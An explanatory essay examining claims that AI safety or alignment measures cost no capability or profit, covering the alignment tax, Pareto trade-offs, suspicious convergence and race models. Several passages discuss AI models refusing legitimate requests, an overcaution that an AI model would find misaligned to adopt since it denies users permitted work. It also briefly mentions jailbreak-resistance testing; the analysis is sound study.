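# Motivated win-win reasoning in arguments for AI safety and ethics

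## What the no-cost claim says and how it can be tested

A *win-win claim* is the claim that a measure taken for AI safety, ethics or the welfare of AI systems either preserves or improves capability or profit. People who argue for such measures often make this claim. Some win-win claims are true, but they are also pleasant to believe and useful for persuading companies and funders. This encourages *motivated reasoning*, which means judging evidence by standards that favour the conclusion one wants. It can happen without anyone lying. A researcher who hopes that a safety method does not reduce capability may run one test, see no loss and stop, but would have looked for a bug if the test had shown a large loss. The motive does not make the claim false, but it is a reason to check the claim as carefully as one would check bad news. The same applies to the opposite claim, that safety must be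 ruinously expensive, which suits a company that would rather not pay for it.

The claim comes from very different sources. Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at Stanford's business school, "It's actually really good for business to be safe", in a conversation published on 29 June (McDowell, 2026). *SAVeR²* (2026), a research paper from November, presents a training method as making AI models safer "without compromising the general capability". The corporate sustainability version of the claim is much older. A recent example is *Companies save US$80-94 billion by implementing emissions reductions initiatives since 2024* (2026), a 17 June press release from CDP, a non-profit that collects companies' environmental data. It puts the average "potential benefit" of responding to physical climate risk at up to US$10 for every US$1 companies spend.

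### Four claims that run together

Amodei, the safety researchers and CDP are claiming different things, and each claim needs different evidence. At least four versions are in circulation:

1. **Identity.** The two goals are really the same goal.
2. **Zero cost.** The goals differ, but this measure serves one without hurting the other.
3. **Pays for itself.** The measure costs something and brings in at least as much.
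4. **Worth it.** Society gains more than the measure costs, although someone loses.

Only identity, zero cost and pays-for-itself are win-win claims.

The identity claim is the boldest and the easiest to refute, because a single case in which the goals diverge is enough. Amodei came close to making it when she said that until recently safety and business had been "100% in alignment", since business customers do not want a model that makes things up or behaves unpredictably. But she also gave a counterexample, in which Anthropic had held back a new class of model from most of its customers because of what it could do in cyberattacks, although the customers wanted it. "The tension is about time," she said. Her brother Dario, the company's chief executive, had said in February that its safety work made commercial pressure even harder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’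 alternative to OpenAI* (2026). Both Amodeis can be right if safety and sales align on most of the product and conflict over release dates, but in that case the goals are not identical.

Vaguer wording is harder to interpret. In the World Business Council for Sustainable Development's *Business Breakthrough Barometer 2026* (2026), Jayant Acharya, chief executive of the Indian steel company JSW Steel, says that sustainability and competitiveness "increasingly go hand in hand". This could mean that they are one goal, or that they happen to be rising together at the moment. A reader who accepts the second meaning may come to believe the first.

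The no-cost claim is a narrower claim about a particular measure, and measurements can settle it. It is easily confused with the claim that a cost is small or can probably be removed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic text to the data from which a model first learns. It reports "a marginal effect on general capabilities", which the researchers are optimistic about fixing with minor changes. That effect is still a cost, even if it is small and might be fixed. The paper also explains that a low cost matters because developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique that is easy to add and does little damage to performance. This is a good reason to look for such techniques, but it isn't evidence that a given technique does little damage.

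Testing a claim that a measure pays for itself requires checking what the money bought. CDP's ten-dollar figure concerns floods or droughts that might hit the company itself, so much of that spending is ordinary self-protection, which can be expected to pay. For cutting emissions, which is closer to an ethical measure, CDP gives a lower average return of US$2.4 per dollar. The AI counterpart of the pays-for-itself claim is the "safety dividend" that Kornai and colleagues promised in 2023. In a passage quoted in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*, they say that the more rational the system is, the more capable and the safer it will be.

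The worth-it claim, unlike the no-cost claim, is that reducing AI risk costs money but is worth paying for. The economist Charles Jones makes this claim in a 2025 book chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* He starts from the amount people will pay to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, about $100,000 each, which implies valuing a life at $10 million. The $100,000 is more than a year's GDP per person. If the AI risk would fall within the next two decades, spreading that sum over twenty years gives roughly 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most scenarios in Jones's model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justifiable even if future generations count for nothing. An advocate with a good argument of this kind doesn't need a win-win claim, and refuting the win-win claim doesn't weaken the argument.

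### What alignment is, and where its "tax" came from

*Capability* means how well an AI system performs the tasks people want done. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of test problems. *Alignment* means making the system pursue what its developers or users intend, within stated limits. A system can have one without the other. It may pursue the intended goal but do it badly, or be very good at something nobody asked for.

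The best-known alignment method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A "pretrained" language model has learned to continue text and has no particular tendency to help anyone. In RLHF, people write example answers for the model to imitate, then compare pairs of its own answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the first model is trained further to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This makes the model both better behaved and more useful, which is one reason arguments about the cost of alignment get confused.

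In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued that aligning an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-level abilities or better) would require extra code and testing, and that its builders could not do everything the fastest way. Yudkowsky compared two hypothetical projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep a better than 25% chance of success, while the other cuts every corner. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He supported this estimate with analogies, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch, and not with measurements. He also suspected that people who expected a much smaller delay were failing to make the usual correction for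 optimism about software projects.

According to Wiktionary, the phrase "alignment tax" was first recorded on 29 August 2019, in a talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at an effective altruism conference. Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Yudkowsky had compared the time that two projects take, while Christiano compared a system that robustly tries to do what its user wants with one that is simply more competent. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), the published version of the talk, distinguishes alignment in this sense from competence. A summary posted under *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano's note on the talk, points out that the tax applies only to alignment. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax*, Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax: getting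 people to accept it, through persuasion or coordination between developers, or reducing it through better algorithms.

In current use, the alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra money or time an aligned system requires, or the performance it loses, compared with an otherwise similar unaligned one. The LessWrong forum's entry *Alignment Tax* warns that the word "tax" misleads people into thinking only of money. It also says that with no tax, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system, while with the maximum tax, aligning a system would destroy all of its performance, leaving a choice between unaligned AI and no useful AI. According to the entry, the actual tax is probably somewhere between these extremes. Some writers argue for a *negative* alignment tax, where aligning a system makes it more capable or cheaper.

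### Leike's three taxes

When a single word covers lost performance, money and time, it is easy to show that one of these losses is zero and wrongly conclude that the measure is free. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, separated the three in his essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which appeared on LessWrong in January 2023.

A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A *development tax* is the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers' time, computing, and payments to the people who rate answers. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT, the version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 itself, and that most of this cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the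 delay between having a pretrained model and making it aligned enough to release. For GPT-3 the delay was about nine months. By the time of the essay, OpenAI could reuse enough data and code to do it in three, but Leike warned against assuming the delay would keep shrinking, because more capable models would eventually need techniques that were still under development.

Researchers had usually measured the performance tax as points lost on benchmarks. Leike preferred a measure that converts more directly into money, the percentage of extra *inference* compute the aligned model needs to match the unaligned model's score on a task. Inference compute is the compute a model uses each time it answers, as opposed to the compute used to train it.

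One way to spend the extra compute is "best-of-n": the model writes n answers and some checking procedure keeps the best. If the aligned model always needs the best of two to match its unaligned twin, it writes two answers where the twin writes one, and the tax is 100%. More generally, if a fraction p of tasks needs n answers and the rest need only one, the average task takes 1 + p(n − 1) answers, and the tax is p(n − 1). Leike's other example has the model taking the best of four on 10% of tasks, and the essay multiplies 4 by 10% to get 40%. Counted the same way as the best-of-two case, it should be 30%, since the model would have written one of the four answers anyway. (Forty would be right if the system wrote one answer, threw it away and then started on four new ones.)

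The measure only works with a checker that can identify the best answer, and the checker's own compute should be counted too. It also assumes that more attempts help. If a model refuses a legitimate request every time, no finite T restores the lost performance. Leike counted such refusals as a performance tax that standard benchmarks don't capture. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. The rivals were more widely adopted, though Leike noted that this is only a correlation, as the products also differed in other ways.

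How much a given tax matters depends on who bears it. Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch suppliers. A developer that uses AI systems internally for alignment research could tolerate a much higher one. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%.

### Questions for any no-cost claim

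Claims of "no cost" usually mean no cost to the speaker's own organisation, or to the customers it most wants to keep. When Amodei says that safety is good for business, he means Anthropic's business. Customers waiting for the withheld model, and users whose legitimate requests are refused, are worse off in ways that may never show up in the company's accounts.

The size of the tax depends on the baseline. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score on the same tests afterwards. This measure is clear and easy to compute, but it compares the model with its own past, whereas Yudkowsky's comparison was with a rival project. If a hypothetical model scores 70 both before and after a month of safety training, its tax by this definition is zero. But if spending that month on mathematics training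 could have raised the score to 74, the developer has given up four points.

The choice of starting model also matters. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 with more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most of alignment's large apparent benefit over a raw pretrained model plausibly comes from learning to follow instructions, and Leike adds that the comparison leaves out content restrictions. Measuring how those restrictions affect a model's usefulness would require a second model with the same instruction training but no restrictions.

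*SAVeR²* counts only a loss of reasoning ability as the tax, so a model could become worse at writing or translation and still pass. An unchanged reasoning score on one set of tests may also be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, finds that the trade-off appears under particular training and testing procedures, and that different studies have measured different aspects of it. It recommends measuring safety, fit with people's preferences and usefulness together, without assuming that a loss is unavoidable. The same caution applies to assuming that there is no loss. The safety measurement is easy to forget, but it is necessary because a safety measure that does nothing would also show no loss of ability.

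Whether a no-cost claim holds can depend on the period it covers. Amodei qualified his "100% in alignment" with "until pretty recently". CDP puts the median payback time at 1.3 years for reducing waste and reusing materials, and at 2.1 years for saving energy in production, so a manager who answers for this year's results could truthfully call both a cost. A before-and-after test can instead miss the cost of delay. If a model spends nine months in alignment work and its benchmark scores don't change, the test puts the alignment tax at zero, regardless of how much a competitor sold during those months.

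## When one choice can serve two goals

A measure can raise safety without lowering capability only if the developer wasn't already making full use of what it had. Economists show this by plotting every option on a graph, with capability on one axis and safety on the other. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of options from which a developer can't improve one goal without losing some of the other. An option short of the frontier is *dominated*, meaning some other option does at least as well on both goals and better on one. *Slack* is the room a dominated option leaves for improving both goals. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper about AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, draws the frontier between the quality of a system's work and its drift away from aligned behaviour.

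A real win-win uses up slack, meaning room to improve one goal without hurting the other. Suppose a model scores 80 for capability and 40 for safety, and better training could bring those scores to 90 and 40, 80 and 60, or 85 and 50. The third option improves both scores, but it leaves the developer five points of capability behind a rival that started with the same scores and used all its slack on capability.

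Safety training can reduce a model's general ability more than necessary. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) compares ways of training only some of a language model's attention heads, the small components that relate the words of a text to one another. When safety training changed the heads on which general ability depends most, a Mistral model scored 27.78% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gets 25%. A correction that removes the conflict between the safety and usefulness updates raised the score to 51.43%. Applying the same correction to heads with little conflict gave 53.46%, so the uncorrected method lost about half of the achievable score. But these results only compare methods of safety training with each other. Showing that safety training doesn't reduce general ability would require a comparison with the model before any safety training.

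*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes two options that closely match Christiano's two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. The options are to push the safety-usefulness frontier outward or to get the developer to sacrifice more usefulness, and only the first can produce a win-win.

Slack also needs an explanation. If a change would make a product both safer and better, why hasn't a company that wants better products already made it? There may be a good reason, such as the technique being only a month old. The Porter hypothesis, that environmental rules can push firms into profitable improvements they had overlooked, is a claim about this kind of slack.

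### The price of a safety requirement

Let x stand for everything a developer chooses about a system, C(x) for its capability and S(x) for its safety. The developer wants to maximise C(x) subject to S(x) ≥ s, where s is the minimum acceptable level of safety. The standard method is to maximise

C(x) + λ[S(x) − s]

where λ, the *multiplier*, is zero or positive. At the solution, λ is the price of safety: the capability that the developer would lose by raising the minimum by one small unit. *CLAUSE* (2025), which describes a question-answering system with limits on time and text, states the general result. The multiplier on a limit equals the performance that the system would gain if someone relaxed the limit by one unit.

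The solution also satisfies λ[S(x) − s] = 0, so at least one of the two factors must be zero. If the most capable system is safer than the minimum, the constraint does not *bind* and λ is zero. If the system only just meets the minimum, the constraint binds and λ is normally positive. (It can still be zero at the exact borderline, where the most capable system happens to sit right at the minimum.)

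If a developer already gets as much capability as it can, a safety requirement that doesn't reduce capability is one it would have met anyway. Such a requirement doesn't change the system, though it may guard against the developer later changing its mind. A safety measure can change the system without reducing capability only if the developer wasn't already getting as much capability as it could.

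In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculated a rate for trading helpfulness against harm in small language models. They generated several answers to each prompt, scored them with one model for helpfulness and another for harm, and kept the answer with the highest value of helpfulness minus λ times harm. They chose the smallest λ that kept average harm within a set limit, which is zero if the limit is met without a penalty. For Llama 3.2-3B, λ was 0.6, so the system would give up to 0.6 points of helpfulness to avoid one point of harm. Smaller values let harm exceed the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. The 0.6 depends on the scales of those two scoring models, so it doesn't carry over to other systems.

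The measured trade-off also depends on the judge. When Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers, changing λ made little difference to either rating. GPT's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate scoring models. The researchers concluded that GPT tends to combine both into one impression of quality. If so, its ratings will rarely show a conflict between the two goals.

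### Why the first units are nearly free

Suppose that moving a distance d from the most capable system towards safety leaves capability at 100 − d² and increases safety by 10d.

| Distance d | Safety gained | Capability lost | Price of the next small unit of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 30 | 9 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 60 | 36 | 1.2 |

The top of a smooth hill is flat, so the first step away from it loses almost nothing. A benchmark with an error of one point either way would usually miss the loss at d = 0.5, and a researcher could honestly report no measurable loss. Someone who scaled that loss up in proportion to six times as much safety would expect to lose 1.5 points but would actually lose 9.

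Language models can behave in roughly this way. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, studied *steering*, which adds a chosen set of numbers to a model's internal activity while it answers, in order to push its behaviour in some direction. They measured helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. Under their assumptions, this probability can be no higher than

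P₀ / [P₀ + k(1 − P₀)(1 + cv²)]

where P₀ is the probability without steering, v is the strength of the push, and k and c are constants that depend on the model and the question. Near v = 0 this ceiling falls with the square of v, because a push that is irrelevant to the question acts like random noise on the possible answers. Alignment follows a different curve, which rises roughly in a straight line and then flattens as the model approaches perfect behaviour. At high strengths, each further push therefore buys less safety as well as having done more damage.

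The experiments matter more for judging whether weak steering is harmless, because a ceiling on helpfulness can only show that strong steering must do harm. Wolf and colleagues steered two versions of Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, pushing the raw version away from harmful and racist answers and the RLHF-trained version towards them. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of the average behaviour, while the loss on questions about law, genetics and computer science was still moderate. Performance on programming tasks also peaked near zero steering and fell along a similar curve. The researchers leave ordinary retraining to future work, since its side effects may not be random.

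The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* is designed to create this flatness. It adjusts each safety update so that, to a first approximation, a proxy for capability does not change. This removes the part of the capability loss that grows in proportion to the size of the update, but not the part that grows with its square. The update can also still reduce any ability that the proxy doesn't measure.

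None of this applies where capability has no flat peak. A developer that could always use more computing power isn't at a peak in computing power, and each hour it moves from training to safety testing lowers capability by about as much as the next. If capability were 100 − 2d, the first units of safety would reduce it as much as later ones. A first step that sacrifices almost no capability is plausible for a small adjustment to a finely tuned system, but much less plausible for money, staff or weeks of delay.

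### Suspicious convergence

A bolder claim is that the safest option is also the most profitable. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about effective altruism (the movement to do good as effectively as possible), named this pattern *suspicious convergence*. In his example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver says that donating to the opera is best for that too.

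Suspicion of win-win claims rests partly on statistics. When many options are scored on two goals, the same option comes first on both if the scores are perfectly correlated, but if they are unrelated, knowing which option is best for one goal doesn't help predict which is best for the other. Most real pairs of goals fall somewhere in between, so a high score on one raises the expected score on the other, though usually not to the highest score any option gets.

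Suppose that there are 1,000 options and that scores on both goals follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. As Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, explains, the expected score of the best option grows with the number of options. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate it for n options as

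(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

in standard deviations above the mean. For n = 1,000 this gives 3.24. If the correlation between the goals is r, the winner on the first goal has an expected score of about 3.24r on the second. With r = 0.5 that is 1.62, a score that about 53 of the 1,000 options would beat. Even with r = 0.9 it is 2.92, which about two would beat. Oliver's opera could easily be a good choice for human welfare. It is unlikely to be the best one.

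The chance that the same option is best for both goals depends heavily on the number of options. With two options, the chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the options' scores on the two goals. When r = 0.5, that is two-thirds. As the number of options grows, the chance falls towards zero unless the correlation is perfect.

Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2015) gives two reasons why the best option for one goal differs from the best option for another. The first is chance, since very good options far outnumber the best ones and some of them will happen to do better on the other factors that affect the second goal. In Lewis's basketball example, height helps and players in the top American league average about 6′7″, yet thousands of taller American men don't play in it. The second reason is that people who optimise hard for one goal start to sacrifice the other.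 Running and throwing ability go together in the general population, but elite runners and elite throwers train differently. This is also a reason to expect safety and capability to look more compatible in ordinary products than in systems that a company has optimised as hard as it can.

After considering the statistics, Eleanor should consider motive. She should compare the low chance that the opera is best for both goals with the much higher chance that an opera lover would come to think so, whatever the psychological cause. Oliver may still be right, and Lewis warns against treating an accusation of bias as a refutation. A better check is to ask which options Oliver considered before he stopped looking. Someone who wanted the best option for human welfare would look for it directly, rather than start with the best option for the arts and collect reasons in its favour. Similarly, a company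 that says its safest design is also its most profitable should be able to say which other designs it priced.

Lewis's argument doesn't apply to modest claims. "This safeguard is good for safety and doesn't hurt sales much" can be true if just one of many options does fairly well on both, or if there is room to improve safety without losing many sales. "The safest possible policy is the most profitable one" is a stronger claim, because it requires the same policy to rank first on both.

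### When convergence is no surprise

Some readers' replies to Lewis limit the argument considerably. Lewis had listed as suspicious the claim that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste. One reader recalled an argument that several of these benefits have a common cause. Animals did not evolve to be food, and they spend much of the energy they eat on moving and thinking. Producing meat therefore takes more land and water than producing plants and causes more emissions, and the animals suffer. Someone who knows this shouldn't be surprised that one diet does well on several measures. But the explanation gives no reason to expect better health or taste.

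A claim that safety and capability go together should likewise include a mechanism that shows where the agreement ends. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) offers a partial example. Reward models trained on harmlessness beat those trained on helpfulness on tests designed to penalise answers that look helpful but are imprecise, so harmlessness training carries over to one part of helpfulness. The helpfulness-trained models still did best on standard helpfulness tests, and models trained on both goals didn't consistently match those trained on a single goal.

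Another reply was that "vegan" covers many diets, so the best diet for animals and the best diet for the environment could both be vegan without being the same diet. Lewis accepted that this makes the coincidence less surprising, but still thought it odd for a minority of all possible diets to keep coming top on one criterion after another. Similarly, "safety" can cover hundreds of safety measures, some of them profitable, without any one being both the safest and the most profitable. Convergence is also more likely when there are few options. If a regulator allows only two designs, one of them may well be better at everything.

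Sometimes the second goal depends on the first. If what matters most about the far future is whether people then care about animals, a charity that spreads concern for animals could be the best choice for the far future, and the reasoning would be short and explicit. A selection effect also influences who makes these arguments. A reader who ran a poverty charity pointed out that event organisers often ask charity leaders to defend their own cause as the best for every purpose. A safety researcher whose employer asks for the business case may be in the same position.

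*Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart* gives Arnold Schwarzenegger as an example of extreme success on several measures. He was a champion bodybuilder, a film star, a state governor and a property millionaire. Lewis accepted that such cases can occur when scores have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. The 3.24r calculation would be the wrong one to use in that case, or if success on one measure directly caused success on another, as fame from films plausibly helps in an election.

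One reader suggested adding to Lewis's list of suspicious claims the claim that building huge language models is both a good way to increase AI capabilities and the best thing for alignment and safety. This could be true if, for instance, safety research needs very capable models to study. Its defenders would have to show that building these models is better for safety than the alternatives, including studying existing models.

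### Dials that nobody can remove

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that every approach to building AGI will contain some dial with "safer but less capable" at one end and "more capable but less safe" at the other. One of his examples is testing before release. Some testing improves capability because the developers learn how their system works. Beyond a certain point, more testing would still catch more dangers, but the staff and computing power would improve capability more if used elsewhere. Keeping humans in the loop slows a system down. Internet access, money and extra computers make it more useful but also make a failure harder to contain. A system that is very cautious about laws and social norms will pass up some actions that would have turned out well.

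Byrnes wanted to stop people from rejecting a safety proposal merely because it contains such a dial. A proposal is hopeless if a safe system could never match an unsafe one, however much time or money it was given, and would also be too weak to help with safety research. Otherwise, the useful question is how large the tax is.

The argument is convincing about adjustable settings in general, but it doesn't show that every adjustment requires a large sacrifice. Capability peaks at some amount of testing, as in the table, and testing a little more than that may reduce capability very little. The argument does rule out adding safety of every kind indefinitely without ever reaching a trade-off.

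Safety can also require more investment as AI systems become more capable. In *Safety tax functions* and a companion essay on AI, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt treats the safety tax as a function of capability, meaning the amount developers must invest to stay safe at each level. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the tax rises and later falls. AI systems about as capable as humans would have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, so preventing one would take little investment. The tax would peak at mild to moderate superintelligence, when systems are somewhat more capable than people. By the time much stronger systems arrive, researchers may have found designs that are safe by construction and need little supervision.

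The required tax peaks because AI will do more and more of the research. The tax rises if AI speeds up capability work more than safety work, and falls if it does the reverse. Cotton-Barratt expects capability research to be easier to automate at first, because progress in it is easier to measure. AI might also make a high tax easier to bear by helping companies and governments coordinate. Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this account, which contains no measurements. One reader doubted the later fall, putting the chance that a superintelligent system would by default have the philosophical competence to avoid catastrophe at only 30 or 40%. Still, the account gives a reason not to extrapolate from one generation of models to the next. A safety measure may involve no trade-off on today's models because they don't yet need the measures that would involve one.

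### A small tax in a race

Competition can turn a small loss of speed into a large loss of money. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a simple game in which two companies race. In each round, a company that develops safely advances 1 step and a company that develops unsafely advances 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever is ahead at the end takes a prize. Two companies that develop safely for nine rounds tie at 9 steps and split the prize. If one of them develops unsafely for just one of those rounds, it reaches 9.5 and takes the whole prize, doubling its winnings with a lead of less than 6%.

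Unsafe rounds also raise the chance of a setback that wipes out everything the company has earned, so the best choice depends on the size of that risk. But both companies are tempted to choose unsafe rounds. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an influential race model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which each firm can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to do the same. Every firm gets nothing if there is a disaster, so they all have a reason to avoid one, but they still take more risk than they would without the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a two-player race on people and found that players who fell behind turned to unsafe choices. If that holds for companies, safety measures that put a careful developer slightly behind may also make it less willing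 to continue them.

In the race models, a small tax is not always fatal. In *Both eyes open* (2023), a firm that skips safety usually brings the new technology to market first and wins the main prize. Firms still choose safety out of self-interest if the risk is high enough, and skip it if the risk is low enough. At risk levels in between, which form a "dilemma zone", society would prefer safe development but firms don't choose it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a similar result by Fudenberg and Koh for two firms that share the risk of a disaster. The firms race indefinitely when the risk is low and don't race when it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold a slower pace. All these results depend on the prize going mostly to the winner. In a market where the second-best product still sells well, a 2% tax would cost a firm closer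 to 2%.

Reducing the tax can improve safety, but it doesn't always. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competitors that divide their resources between safety and performance. Cheaper inputs don't always make them safer, because they may spend the savings on performance. A small subsidy to one competitor may not improve safety either, but a subsidy large enough to leave the others no chance of winning lets the recipient stop racing and concentrate on safety.

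Koen Holtman, replying to Byrnes, objected that a lower tax is not always better. Holtman thought society should look first for safety measures it can force selfish companies to use, which means measures outsiders can check. Byrnes agreed about checking but held that the size of the tax still matters, since more people will accept a 0.1% tax than an 80% tax under the same enforcement. Redwood Research adds that a developer under pressure from regulators, staff or the public will adopt whatever satisfies them at the least cost to itself. The developer can then pass over a cheap, effective safeguard for a more expensive one that is easier to explain or verify.

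## The argument that safety is a form of capability

Some people argue that safety and capability are largely the same thing, which leaves little to trade off. Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant to tidy a spreadsheet of invoices, and it deletes every row without a payment date, which removes all the unpaid invoices. The assistant misread what the manager wanted, so it is both less aligned and less useful than one that would have kept those rows. Training that helps a model work out what people mean improves both alignment and usefulness, so even a company that cared only about sales would pay for it.

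This argument is stronger than a bare claim that safety and capability go together, because it includes a mechanism. But the mechanism covers only mistakes that users notice and dislike, and most of the dispute is about how much of safety consists of avoiding such mistakes.

### Who makes the argument

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument briefly in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), writing that safety and capability often have to advance together and that it is "a false dichotomy to talk about them separately". Altman's evidence was that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This is an example of capability helping safety research, rather than of safety making a model more capable. The claim that capability helps safety is also convenient for a company that wants to build more capable models. Altman added that the ratio of safety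 progress to capability progress should increase, but checking whether it has requires talking about the two separately.

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, made a longer case in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024). A negative tax would give developers a reason to adopt alignment even if they don't care about safety. AE Studio thinks this matters because the commercial drive towards powerful AI is too strong to stop. It called the idea "fairly speculative and optimistic". It claimed that some alignment techniques move the whole frontier of safety and capability outward, but accepted that developers could still give up some safety for more capability.

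The essay grew out of AE Studio's survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 65% disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive, and about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be much more hostile to capabilities work. But someone could give both answers and still think that every alignment method requires giving something up, since compatible goals can still involve trade-offs. The respondents also had a stake in the second question, because a rule against such work might have blocked their own projects.

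In 2025 AE Studio made the case to policymakers in a firmer tone. One version of its new essay compared alignment to clean energy. Another, *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (2025), addressed conservatives and used the F-16 fighter instead. It said, "No, on balance, alignment is not a cost", but added that nobody expects a negative tax from every technique. AE Studio wanted the government to fund neglected alignment research, the kind AE Studio does, and to offer computing credits, grants or preferential contracts to companies that adopt good alignment methods.

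Neither analogy supports the no-cost claim very well. The F-16's designers insisted on a light, agile aircraft when military leaders wanted heavily armed ones, and the plane outfought heavier rivals. But lightness was a means of winning air battles, so the example involves only one goal. Clean energy is closer to the case of AI safety, but it was expensive for decades before research, subsidies and mass production made it cheap. AE Studio allows for this when it says that early investment will bring down any initial overhead, but that is different from claiming that alignment has no cost.

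The December 2025 essay *Alignment Is Capability* puts the identity claim in its title.

### The evidence from RLHF

Everyone who makes this argument relies on RLHF as evidence. AE Studio's main example is GPT-4, which is far more useful and far better behaved than the pretrained model it was built from. All the leading AI companies adopted RLHF, and AE Studio thinks they did so because competition required it, not because they feared a catastrophe. Their adoption of RLHF is good evidence that it pays, since they were spending their own money. In a 2022 paper that AE Studio quotes, Anthropic's researchers reported that their alignment training had improved large models, although models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters became less capable. They concluded that aligned behavior "is just another capability".

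Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had a similar experience with Sparrow, an early DeepMind chatbot. He had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but it worked, and he decided that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Richard Ngo, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, quotes him on this in *What just happened?* (2026).

RLHF made models more useful and less likely to produce toxic or dangerous answers, but it doesn't follow that the reduction in harmful answers caused the gain in usefulness, or that it had no downside. As with InstructGPT, much of GPT-4's gain over the raw model may come from learning to follow instructions, and GPT-4 could still be worse than a version with no refusal training.

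AE Studio's other examples are weaker. It cites OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons in writing before it answers, as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both capability and safety. o1 did four times better than its predecessor on a hard test of resistance to *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), but OpenAI didn't say in its public documentation whether it had rewarded individual steps. AE Studio also hopes to build systems with something like empathy, which would automatically take other people's interests into account. It suspects that such systems would be more capable as well as safer, but presents this as an idea to investigate.

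The 2025 essay lists ten research papers as examples of alignment giving a competitive advantage. For four of them, the main finding AE Studio describes is a better score on mathematics, common-sense or planning problems, with no separate test of safety. In one of the four, a model generates, recombines and refines its own answers, which AE Studio calls "aligning the inference process itself". By that usage, anything that makes a model get more answers right counts as alignment. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, also on the list, found that averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best balance between keeping old abilities and gaining alignment. Reducing the tax in this way still implies that alignment training can make a model less capable.

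### Winning by definition

If "aligned" means "does what users want" and "capable" means "does what users want well", then alignment improves capability by definition. No evidence could then refute the argument, but it would no longer apply to safety measures that users don't want.

The first reader to reply to AE Studio's 2024 essay made this objection with two practical examples. RLHF raters usually reward both helpfulness and harmlessness. The reader thought that if a company asked them to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably become more capable, because it would stop refusing requests. The second example was an AI agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. Checking whether the action will work makes the agent more capable. Checking whether it is also ethical uses the same technique but takes a little longer, so the ethical check has a small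 positive tax.

In reply, AE Studio distinguished techniques that developers can use for either alignment or capability from techniques that inherently improve both, and put RLHF in the second group. It thought that counting refusals as lost capability might be a stretch, because RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and the raw model, and that difference goes far beyond refusing to use rude words. This is true, but AE Studio was again comparing GPT-4 with the raw model, while the reader had asked about a model trained only to be helpful.

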